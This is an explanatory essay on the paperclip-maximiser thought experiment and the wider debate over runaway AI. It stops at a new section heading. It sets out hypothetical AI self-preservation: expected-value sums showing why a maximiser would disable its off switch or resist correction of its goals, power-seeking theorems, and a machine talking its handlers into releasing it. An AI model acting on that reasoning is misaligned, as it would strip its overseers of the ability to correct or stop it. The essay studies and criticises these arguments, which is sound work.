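# The paperclip maximiser and the dispute over whether runaway AI distracts from present harms

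## Where the paperclip example came from and what it says

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined superintelligent AI whose only final goal, the one thing it pursues for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to illustrate how a very capable machine could ruin the world pursuing something trivial. The example has become the best-known picture of runaway AI, an AI system that people can no longer correct or stop and that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

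Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything, from scientific discovery to sound judgement and dealing with others. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't qualify because it could only play chess. Corporations don't qualify either, because they aren't integrated like a single intellect and do many things worse than one person does. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, but companies do build and sell AI agents, which are systems that use tools to take actions over many steps, for instance by running code or using websites. Misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend, can arise at any level of ability. In a system powerful enough to resist correction, it could amount to an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or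 of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

The dispute over the example is largely about priorities. AI systems already cause what are usually called present harms, including discrimination, sexual deepfakes, fraud, surveillance and lost work. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball adds the pollution of public information, the theft of intellectual property and energy-hungry data centres. He reports that many of the people who have warned about such harms for years regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Those who fear runaway AI reply that nobody could repair its damage afterwards, so prevention has to start early.

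### Two passages in the 2003 paper

Bostrom describes the contents of his six-page paper as a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas". It mentions paperclips in two sentences, which appear in different places and serve different purposes.

The paperclips first appear in Bostrom's list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies, under the point that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have the service of humanity as its highest goal and no desire to revolt. It could also have a goal that is "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would then resist any attempt to alter that goal. Bostrom uses the paperclips here only as an example of an alien motive and describes no catastrophe. He is arguing against anthropomorphism, which he considers a rich source of misconceptions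 about AI. His argument counts equally against the film plot in which enslaved robots rise up and the hope that a clever machine would come to share human values by itself. Philosophers now call the underlying claim, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, the orthogonality thesis.

The catastrophe comes three sections later, where Bostrom asks whether people should delay or accelerate the development of superintelligence. He sees the main danger as a failure to give the machine philanthropic goals, which could happen in two ways. Its creators might deliberately build it to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team of programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system" and produce a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips. That machine would turn "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing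 facilities". Bostrom then describes a subtler failure, a false utopia that people would at first judge desirable, though they would have irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

Bostrom's claim that this mistake, unlike an ordinary engineering mistake, could not be corrected depends on earlier parts of the paper. There he supposes that the first superintelligence might have no rival and could thwart any attempt to interfere with its top goal. He also thinks that AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days, which would leave the programmers little time to notice the mistake.

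Bostrom concluded in the paper that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably develop it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take the gamble at some point. He also thought advanced nanotechnology posed an existential risk of its own, through war or terrorism. If nanotechnology arrived first, humanity would have to survive that risk and then face superintelligence as well, whereas a superintelligence that arrived first might help remove the danger from nanotechnology.

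That argument depends on the order in which two technologies arrive, and it is only as good as the 2003 guess about nanotechnology. Bostrom's emphasis had shifted by 2014, when he said in an interview that a sane and well-coordinated humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to proceed safely, and might then wait another generation or two to check its reasoning for flaws. He did not expect this to happen, adding, "Unfortunately, we do not have the ability to pause."

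### Forerunners

The worry behind the paperclip example is much older than the example itself. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* about machines that work too fast for people to interrupt them. He wrote that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure that the purpose they have put into it is the one they really want. Wiener was thinking of programs that learned to play games and automated military decisions, and his argument did not require a machine smarter than its makers.

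The British statistician I. J. Good supplied that element in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom's 2003 list includes the line about the last invention almost word for word.

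A third precursor is the closest in form to the paperclip example. In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, with the suggestion that a program built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* compares this with a computer whose goal is to make paperclips, which would also end up taking the Earth's resources, although the two goals have nothing in common. Russell and Norvig say only that Minsky "once suggested" the idea, so it is uncertain whether he had it before Bostrom wrote.

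### How human bodies entered the story

Most people encounter the example in a later, more gruesome form. In The Irish Times, Mark O'Connell, who wrote a book about Bostrom's circle, tells of a stationery company that instructs its superintelligent AI to maximise production. The AI converts all available matter, "including all carbon-based lifeforms", into paperclips or the means of making them. The 2003 paper contains no stationery company, no instruction and no mention of what happens to human bodies.

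The detail about human bodies comes from an interview that the Huffington Post (2014) published in August, around the release of Bostrom's book on superintelligence. In *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Kathleen Miles asked Bostrom why an AI that improves itself and gathers resources would endanger people. He answered with the paperclip example and gave two reasons why the AI would do better without humans. People might decide to switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies "contain a lot of atoms that could be made into paper clips".

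Bostrom was joining the paperclips to an image that was already in circulation. In a 2008 book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has written insistently on the subject for two decades, wrote that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* quotes this sentence at the top of the page, although the sentence does not mention paperclips.

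The 2014 version gives the machine a reason to get rid of people, whereas in the 2003 text they would presumably die because it rebuilds the planet they live on. Bostrom's 2014 answer mentions the threat of being switched off first, and then the atoms. Miles asked him whether a modest goal, such as making 100 paperclips a day for ten days, would solve the problem. Bostrom thought it would not, because the AI would then try to maximise the probability that it had made exactly the right number. It might go on counting them with ever more accurate equipment, perhaps "the size of the planet or larger". When she proposed human happiness as the goal, he replied that a machine might satisfy it by putting electrodes into everyone's brain. By this stage the paperclips stood for almost any goal that somebody might give a very powerful system.

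### Yudkowsky's reading

Yudkowsky objects to the usual telling for a different reason. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on LessWrong, the online forum he founded, many people took the example to be about an AI explicitly instructed to manufacture paperclips. On that reading, the humans gave the machine the wrong goal, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment. Yudkowsky has since stated that the intended lesson was a failure of inner alignment, in which humans give the AI some other goal, perhaps a sensible one, but its internal processes settle on a goal that looks completely arbitrary to humans. The new name reflects this, because the machine fills the universe with tiny molecular shapes that nobody asked for and that just happen to look like paperclips.

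Both readings use the same mathematical definition of the agent. In LessWrong's separate entry *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky and other editors define it as an agent that always takes the action it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips. More exactly, its utility function (the rule by which it scores possible futures) is proportional to the total number of seconds that all paperclips last, added up over the lifetime of the universe. Human life affects the score only if it changes how many paperclips there are or how long they last. The readings differ over how an agent might come to have such a utility function, which the definition does not cover.

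That no sane company would order a superintelligence to maximise paperclips is a fair objection to the version with the stationery company. It does not apply to Yudkowsky's version, in which the order was fine and the training went wrong. However, his version needs evidence for a stronger claim, that building an AI can produce a goal far from the one its makers intended and that they would fail to notice in time.

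It is harder to establish whether this was the original lesson. The revision history on LessWrong shows that editors first credited the idea to Bostrom's 2003 paper, then to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003, and finally to Yudkowsky alone, on a mailing list for extropians, a group of technological optimists. An editor also replaced a flat statement about the originally intended lesson with a report of what Yudkowsky has since said about it. Bostrom's published wording does not settle the question, because the AI's programmers make "a big mistake in designing its goal system", which could mean either that they wrote down a foolish goal or that they built a system that acquired one.

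LessWrong's editors say the example uses paperclips because it needed a goal that nobody was likely to implement and that seemed to carry little danger or emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

### From the seminar room to the front page

For its first decade the example circulated mainly among philosophers and online enthusiasts. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* brought it to a much larger audience in 2014. The Financial Times reported that Bill Gates strongly recommended the book and that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced similar fears. In the same article, an Oxford colleague of Bostrom's, who did not want to criticise him by name, placed runaway superintelligence outside the top ten existential threats and called it a problem for the second half of the century. Bostrom told Miles that perhaps six people in the world were working full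 time on how to control such a system.

The example entered popular culture in 2017, when the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game. The player plays the AI, starting by clicking a button to make one paperclip at a time and ending by converting all the matter in the universe into paperclips.

The fear reached governments in 2023 through two short public documents, neither of which mentions paperclips. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among those who signed. The letter raised the prospect of losing control of civilisation to nonhuman minds, but it also covered propaganda and the automation of jobs. In May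 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible.

The most intense coverage so far began on 8 September 2026, when a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill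 everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that his post had more than 125 million views. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested.

Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague, supported him the next day. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

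The figure was reported more widely than its qualifications. It was Hubinger's personal estimate, not a company forecast, as the Financial Express noted in *'AI could kill all humans'*, and he described the risk from today's models as low. Coxon made a similar point in a CNN interview that the International Business Times quoted in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030*, saying, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." O'Connell, in The Irish Times, gives the estimate of about 10 per cent as Coxon's own. Hinton called Hubinger's number "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight* but offered no calculation to support it. Ball complains in Prospect that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best.

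The paperclip example returned to the news while AI executives were themselves calling for a slowdown. IFLScience published an explainer, *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing Us All* (2026), on 12 September. Erik J. Larson's essay for Engelsberg Ideas, *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026), presents the example as better evidence of human fears than of anything about AI. O'Connell does not believe the prediction either, but he applies the image to the technology industry, which he describes as a paperclip maximiser that treats human lives as raw material for profit.

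## The reasoning behind the example, step by step

In 2003 Bostrom described what a paperclip maximiser would do but gave little of the reasoning behind it. He filled much of that gap nine years later, when Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named and defended one thesis about the goals a machine could have and another about the means it would choose. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already reached similar conclusions. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm unless people designed them carefully. Neither of them wrote the argument out as a list of premises, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, remarks that Bostrom's 2014 book doesn't contain a careful formulation either. Put together from their writings, the argument runs roughly like this:

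1. Orthogonality: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.
2. Instrumental convergence: agents with a wide range of final goals would seek the same means, including staying in operation, protecting their goals from change and acquiring resources.
3. Difficulty of specification: the people who build a superintelligence are likely to end up with a machine whose final goal differs from what they want.
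4. Decisive capability: such a machine could get the means it seeks even if people tried to stop it.
5. Conclusion: building a superintelligence is therefore likely to end in catastrophe, even if its goal is as trivial as making paperclips.

Orthogonality is a conceptual claim about which minds are possible. A well-behaved AI system wouldn't refute it, but it also doesn't make bad goals likely. Instrumental convergence is partly conceptual, since it is close to a truism that staying in operation helps with most goals, and partly a prediction that real agents would act on this. The claims about specification and capability are entirely predictions, the first about engineering and the second about the balance of power between a machine and everybody else.

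The conclusion is also a prediction, and it needs all four premises. Someone who is certain of orthogonality might give each of the other three premises an 80 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are. That person should give the argument about a 51 per cent chance of succeeding (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. A machine could use that skill to pursue any goal, so we cannot tell from its abilities alone what it is trying to achieve. His 2012 examples of such goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for ever. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

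Many people respond that a really intelligent being would realise that paperclips don't matter. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make this response more precise by arguing that the case for existential risk relies on two senses of "intelligence". To outwit all of humanity, a machine would need general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on their own goals. Orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a fixed goal. But a machine with general intelligence could ask whether making paperclips was worthwhile, and it is unclear why a machine without general intelligence should be able to overpower everyone.

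Bostrom's 2012 paper suggests a reply. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares what happens to him on a future Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be brilliant at planning, and planning is what makes a machine powerful. He likewise allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but argues that a machine could lack the ability to understand them and still have a great effect on the world.

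This reply shows that a brilliant planner with a worthless goal is possible, which is all orthogonality claims. It doesn't show that a machine with a broad enough understanding to do science and politics would leave its goal unexamined. However, a machine that examines its goal has a reason to drop it only if it has some other standard to judge it by, and Müller and Cannon need to explain where that standard would come from.

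Bostrom's defence also assumes a mind with final goals that are stable and strong enough to override everything else. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, points out that Bostrom appeals to such goals to answer critics, and claims only that somebody could program a machine to have them. He acknowledged in 2003 that people may not have a top goal at all.

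*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk in Memphis, gives a reason to expect powerful machines to develop clear goals even if nobody built them that way. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. You could travel in circles for ever, spending money on each leg without ever ending up better off by your own standards. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid every such trap only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro inferred that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove its inconsistencies and approach this ideal.

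Bostrom, who agrees with him on most things, doubts that the pressure is so strong. An agent that never expects to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and saves the effort of removing them. The paperclip argument therefore depends on a further, unstated assumption that a superintelligence would be something like a consistent maximiser. Gallow raises the same doubt more bluntly, asking why a machine that plays chess, writes emails and directs air traffic would have to want anything.

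### The means that most goals share

Omohundro's main example is a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play if somebody turns it off, so by its own standard being turned off is a very bad outcome, and it will try to prevent that. He predicted that without careful design such a robot would also break into other machines to copy itself and would steal resources. Audience members at his early lectures stood up and shouted at him. He later compressed the self-protection argument into a single sentence, and *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends.

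Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge that the machine feels. He observes that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody has a drive to do it. He lists five things that would be useful for a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

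His exceptions matter as much as the list. Software that can copy itself may not try to preserve any particular copy, so long as something with the same goals carries on. An agent may change its own goals to win the trust of partners who can inspect them. Extra intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

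Bostrom's strongest claim is about resources, and it concerns a superintelligence without rivals. Such a machine might be able to build self-copying probes that spread through space, so that one successful launch would eventually bring in the resources of other star systems. Because this would take so little effort, even a machine that cared only about its home planet could find a use for the extra resources, such as building more computers to plan with or stronger defences. An agent without the technology might find expansion a waste of effort, and one with equally powerful competitors might have nowhere to expand. He says nobody yet fully understands how such rivalry would change the reasoning.

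### The off-switch sum

A short calculation shows how a machine can have a reason to resist shutdown even if its goal has nothing to do with survival. Suppose a machine expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips if people leave it on and none if they shut it off. It can disable the switch, but it would make 1,000 fewer paperclips as a result.

If the machine disables the switch, it makes 999,000 clips. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to make 1,000,000 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that people will shut it off. Disabling the switch is the better choice whenever 1,000,000 × (1 − p) is less than 999,000, which happens when p is greater than 0.1 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, leaving the switch alone yields an expected 990,000 clips, so the machine gains 9,000 by disabling it.

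The threshold is the number of clips the machine would give up by resisting, divided by the number it would lose if it were shut down. A machine that expected to make a billion clips, and could disable the switch by giving up the same 1,000, would gain by resisting even if the chance of a shutdown were just over one in a million. More ambitious goals therefore make the incentive stronger. The calculation does not depend on the machine fearing death or being hostile to people.

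This reasoning assumes that the machine has decisive capability, so that disabling the switch always works. Suppose that half of all attempts fail and that people respond to a failure by shutting the machine down for good. An attempt now yields an expected 499,500 clips, and the machine does better to leave the switch alone unless the chance of shutdown is above about 50 per cent. A maximiser that expects to lose a struggle therefore has a good reason to cooperate. Bostrom is not fully reassured by this, because a machine that behaves well only to serve its goal would stop once it expected to do better by other means.

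In 2003, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have decisive capability because of its superior planning and the technologies it could develop. He added that even a machine confined to an isolated computer and able to communicate only through text might persuade its handlers to release it. He cited Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment as evidence, but a person played the machine, so the experiment shows at most that people can persuade other people to do things. Critics who deny that intelligence brings this sort of power reject the argument at this step.

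Bostrom argued in 2014 that a machine with the goal of making exactly a million paperclips would go on counting them, even though it would have no use for one more. An earlier version of this argument appears in a 2012 footnote about an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. The agent scores 1 if it meets the target and 0 if it doesn't, so it will try to make the probability of success as high as possible.

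Suppose that after one count the machine is 99.9 per cent sure that it has made exactly a million clips. A second count might make it 99.99 per cent sure, which adds 0.0009 to its expected score. The gain is tiny, but if the goal gives no weight to electricity, metal or people's lives, the machine has no reason to forgo it. Even with a fixed target, the machine still has an incentive to resist shutdown, because it scores zero if people switch it off after 600,000 clips.

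In Bostrom's argument, the agent keeps checking only if doing so sacrifices nothing it values and no other action would score higher. Designers could change that calculation by penalising the use of resources, or by having the machine stop once it is 99 per cent sure. They would then have to set the right penalty or threshold, and a mistake could bring the original problem back.

### A machine that is unsure of its goal

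Setting a goal is difficult partly because an instruction can differ from what people want in ways that are easy to overlook. Omohundro's chess robot would contain a register that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to maximise that number, it can increase the number without playing chess. The designers can avoid this fault, if they notice it, by writing the goal in terms of real games. Human welfare is much harder to write down, and Bostrom thinks it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare.

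One response is to build a machine that treats its instructions as incomplete. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a game between a person and a robot that aims to do whatever is best for that person but is uncertain what that is. The robot is considering an action and can bypass the off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

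Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, which is 1. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for somebody who judges correctly, that person will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, which is 7. The robot gains 6 more by leaving the switch working than by acting at once, which is the expected loss that the person's veto prevents.

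This depends on several assumptions. The robot's final aim must be the person's good, its probabilities must be reasonable, and it must lose nothing by waiting. The person must know what is good for them and act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the person's decision is the robot's only source of further information. If it had another source, they note, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

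The assumption about human judgement matters more as the robot becomes more confident. The table uses the same payoffs of +10 and −20 and applies to a person who makes the wrong decision equally often whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate above which the robot does better to act at once |
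|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | about 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | about 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | about 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An unsure robot should accept correction even from somebody who is wrong almost half the time, while a robot that is certain should ignore anyone who ever makes a mistake. Ignoring correction is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. A robot that is certain and wrong is dangerous because it will ignore a sensible adult in the same way.

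They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the value of the action follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C), where E[π′] measures how strongly, on average, the person's permission depends on the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty increases the incentive only if the person's decisions depend on what is good for them. If the person pressed the switch at random, the robot would never gain by waiting.

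Too much uncertainty can make a robot less useful to the people who use it. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was less sure than the evidence warranted did less useful work, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. A company that sells such a robot would therefore give up some performance for safety.

Later researchers have given the game a firmer basis. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), chance first decides what the action is worth. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls that version rigorous but artificial, and instead has the person send the robot a message. In this newer version the person has no incentive to lie, and a robot too sure of what an irrational person wants still has less reason to defer, as in the earlier work.

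None of this would restrain Bostrom's original paperclip maximiser, which is certain of its goal and gives no weight to human welfare. But the off-switch game does count against the idea that every intelligent machine must resist shutdown, because whether a machine resists depends on its goal and how certain it is of that goal. The argument therefore depends more heavily on the claim about specification. To build a machine that accepts shutdown, developers would have to give it the right sort of uncertainty about the right aim.

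### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued mainly from examples, and some critics replied that they were projecting human ambitions onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) answered with a mathematical proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The proof uses Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent acting in an environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to others with certain probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that yields the highest expected discounted reward.

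Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect when it starts in state s. R(s) is the reward it gets for starting there, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. E is the average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

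States that give the agent more options have more power. Suppose, for example, that the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent must take that state's reward, and a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/2. If the agent can either stay in a state for ever or move to one other state and stay there, the first state has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

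The main result is that, in environments with certain symmetries, seeking power is optimal for "most" reward functions. To illustrate "most", suppose an agent could end up permanently in one of three places: shutdown, a workshop or a warehouse. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these places in six orders, and only two give shutdown the top reward. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will therefore avoid shutdown in the other four. With a thousand alternatives to shutdown, it would choose shutdown in only one in 1,001 orders.

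The proof generalises this shuffling. For any reward function that makes the narrower option best, swapping the rewards between states produces another that makes the wider option best. The wider option is therefore best under at least as many reward functions as the narrower one, and usually more. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where the game ends if a ghost catches the player. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though hardly any of them resemble the real scoring system.

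The theorem is a good answer to the charge of anthropomorphism. In these environments the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from the layout of the options, and it would hold for an agent with no human traits. But the theorem does not predict how real machines will behave, because it relies on several assumptions, many of which Turner and colleagues state. Their agents follow optimal policies, which learned systems rarely do in complicated settings. The environments are finite and fully observable. The shutdown results apply to agents that maximise long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

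Two further gaps bear more directly on the paperclip argument. First, counting every shuffle equally treats a carefully designed reward function as no more likely than a random rearrangement of it, whereas real designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues reply that avoiding every harmful choice may still be hard. Second, they admit that they have no formal account of when a power-seeking agent would take power from others. Keeping your options open in Pac-Man, for example, doesn't disempower anybody. Their statement that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture.

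Later work by Turner removed the requirement of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to "retargetable" decision procedures, which can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing some setting. Any procedure that chooses according to the expected utility of outcomes qualifies. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner concludes that trained systems will tend to seek power, for most settings of the reward function, to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. Experiments are needed to determine how far today's models do optimise that reward.

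The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such results are enough to support the argument for catastrophe. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) extends the criticism to the leading defences of instrumental convergence. He concludes that none of them establishes a strong version of the thesis, which the argument needs. The feared outcome is that agents acquire so much power that humanity loses its own, so showing that power is useful to most agents isn't enough.

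Defenders can accept much of this. Turner and colleagues claimed to have found sufficient conditions for an incentive to seek power, but they made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. Read this way, the theorems rebut the idea that a machine would resist shutdown only if somebody programmed it to value survival. They don't give a probability of disaster, so anyone who cites them to show that disaster is likely needs other evidence as well.

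### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Gallow objects to the thesis itself. In his definition, Bostrom infers that an agent is likely to pursue certain things from the claim that they would help it reach its goal. Gallow argues that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't going to try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth to him and would probably fail. Similarly, if a superintelligent machine wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving its own mind first would delay the delivery.

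A common reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources at negligible cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, and that anyone who accepts orthogonality should be wary of assuming what a machine wants. This answer works well against general claims about costs, but less well when the agent's goal is known. A paperclip maximiser counts costs in paperclips, so it should build a new factory if the factory produces more clips than it consumes.

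To test the thesis, Gallow imagines an ideally rational machine called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks whether Sia would be more likely than chance to choose some kinds of action over others. With two options, that means a probability above one half. He finds three such biases, towards choices that leave less to luck, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources, and concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

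This convergence is much weaker than Bostrom needs, but Gallow's method limits what the result can refute. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, and he acknowledges that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random. Training might produce a modest desire to finish the job, which would make catastrophe less likely. But it might also produce an open-ended desire to do as much of something as possible, and the case for gathering resources is far stronger for goals like that than it is on average across all conceivable desires.

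The preference for more choices later resembles the result that Turner and colleagues proved, but Gallow warns against equating the preference with a desire for power in the ordinary sense, since having more options can also have drawbacks, including the effort of deciding and the resentment of others. On both approaches, random goals favour keeping options open, but neither shows that an agent would overthrow anybody to do so.

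The strength of a desire also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to exterminate humanity. Nation states seek power but don't obliterate every competitor, partly because they may care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere. A paperclip maximiser, by definition, has no such concern. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), another of Omohundro's papers, makes the same point about the chess robot, whose utility function gives no negative weight to murder. The comparison with states therefore weighs heavily against the claim that any powerful AI would destroy us, but only weakly against the original example. A machine that acquired even a little concern for people from its training might behave more like a state.

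Convergence arguments claim that resources or survival would "promote" an agent's goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin examines what promoting a goal means. It could mean making the goal more likely to come about, or fitting the goal in some other way. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the dangerous form of the convergence thesis. An advocate of the paperclip argument can reply that the first account is built into the definition of an agent that explicitly maximises expected clips, as the off-switch sum shows. That reply defends the sum but limits the argument to agents of that kind.

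The dispute here is over whether a machine would keep the same goals over time. In 2003 Bostrom compared a machine with a friendly goal to a true friend, who would not want to become someone who wished to hurt you. If you want X, and you expect that coming to want Y would make X less likely, you have a reason not to change. He meant this to be reassuring, since a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. But the same reasoning applies to a superintelligence that wants paperclips and discovers that its programmers plan to correct its goal.

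Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. Once it abandons the goal, it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. A paperclip maximiser that switched to collecting stamps would make fewer clips afterwards, but by then it would not be aiming at clips. In an online discussion of the paper, Southan added that somebody who believes an act is wrong may have a moral reason not to become a person who would do it. Advocates of instrumental convergence can't use that reason, because their thesis is meant to hold for agents with no morality.

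A commenter in the same discussion replied that people may well build machines that judge the whole future by their present goals. Such a machine would count the clips in a future where it still makes clips and in one where it collects stamps, and would keep its goal because the first has more. The commenter thinks humans are roughly like this and current AI systems are a little like it. Gallow's calculations lend some support to the idea that a machine would keep its goal, since desire preservation is the only item on Bostrom's list for which he found a bias.

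The reply works for any machine that scores whole futures by a fixed rule, as the paperclip maximiser does under LessWrong's definition. Southan and his co-authors have a stronger case against the broader claim that rationality alone would make any intelligent agent protect its goals. If they are right, a machine might let its makers correct it without being irrational, though it could still have a reason to stop them from switching it off.

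## The case for acting on runaway AI before it is certain

Many people who want governments to act now would grant that the paperclip example doesn't prove anybody will ever build such a machine. They argue that waiting for proof would be reckless, an argument they borrow from fields such as aviation and medicine, where people routinely handle uncertain dangers.

### Price's principle

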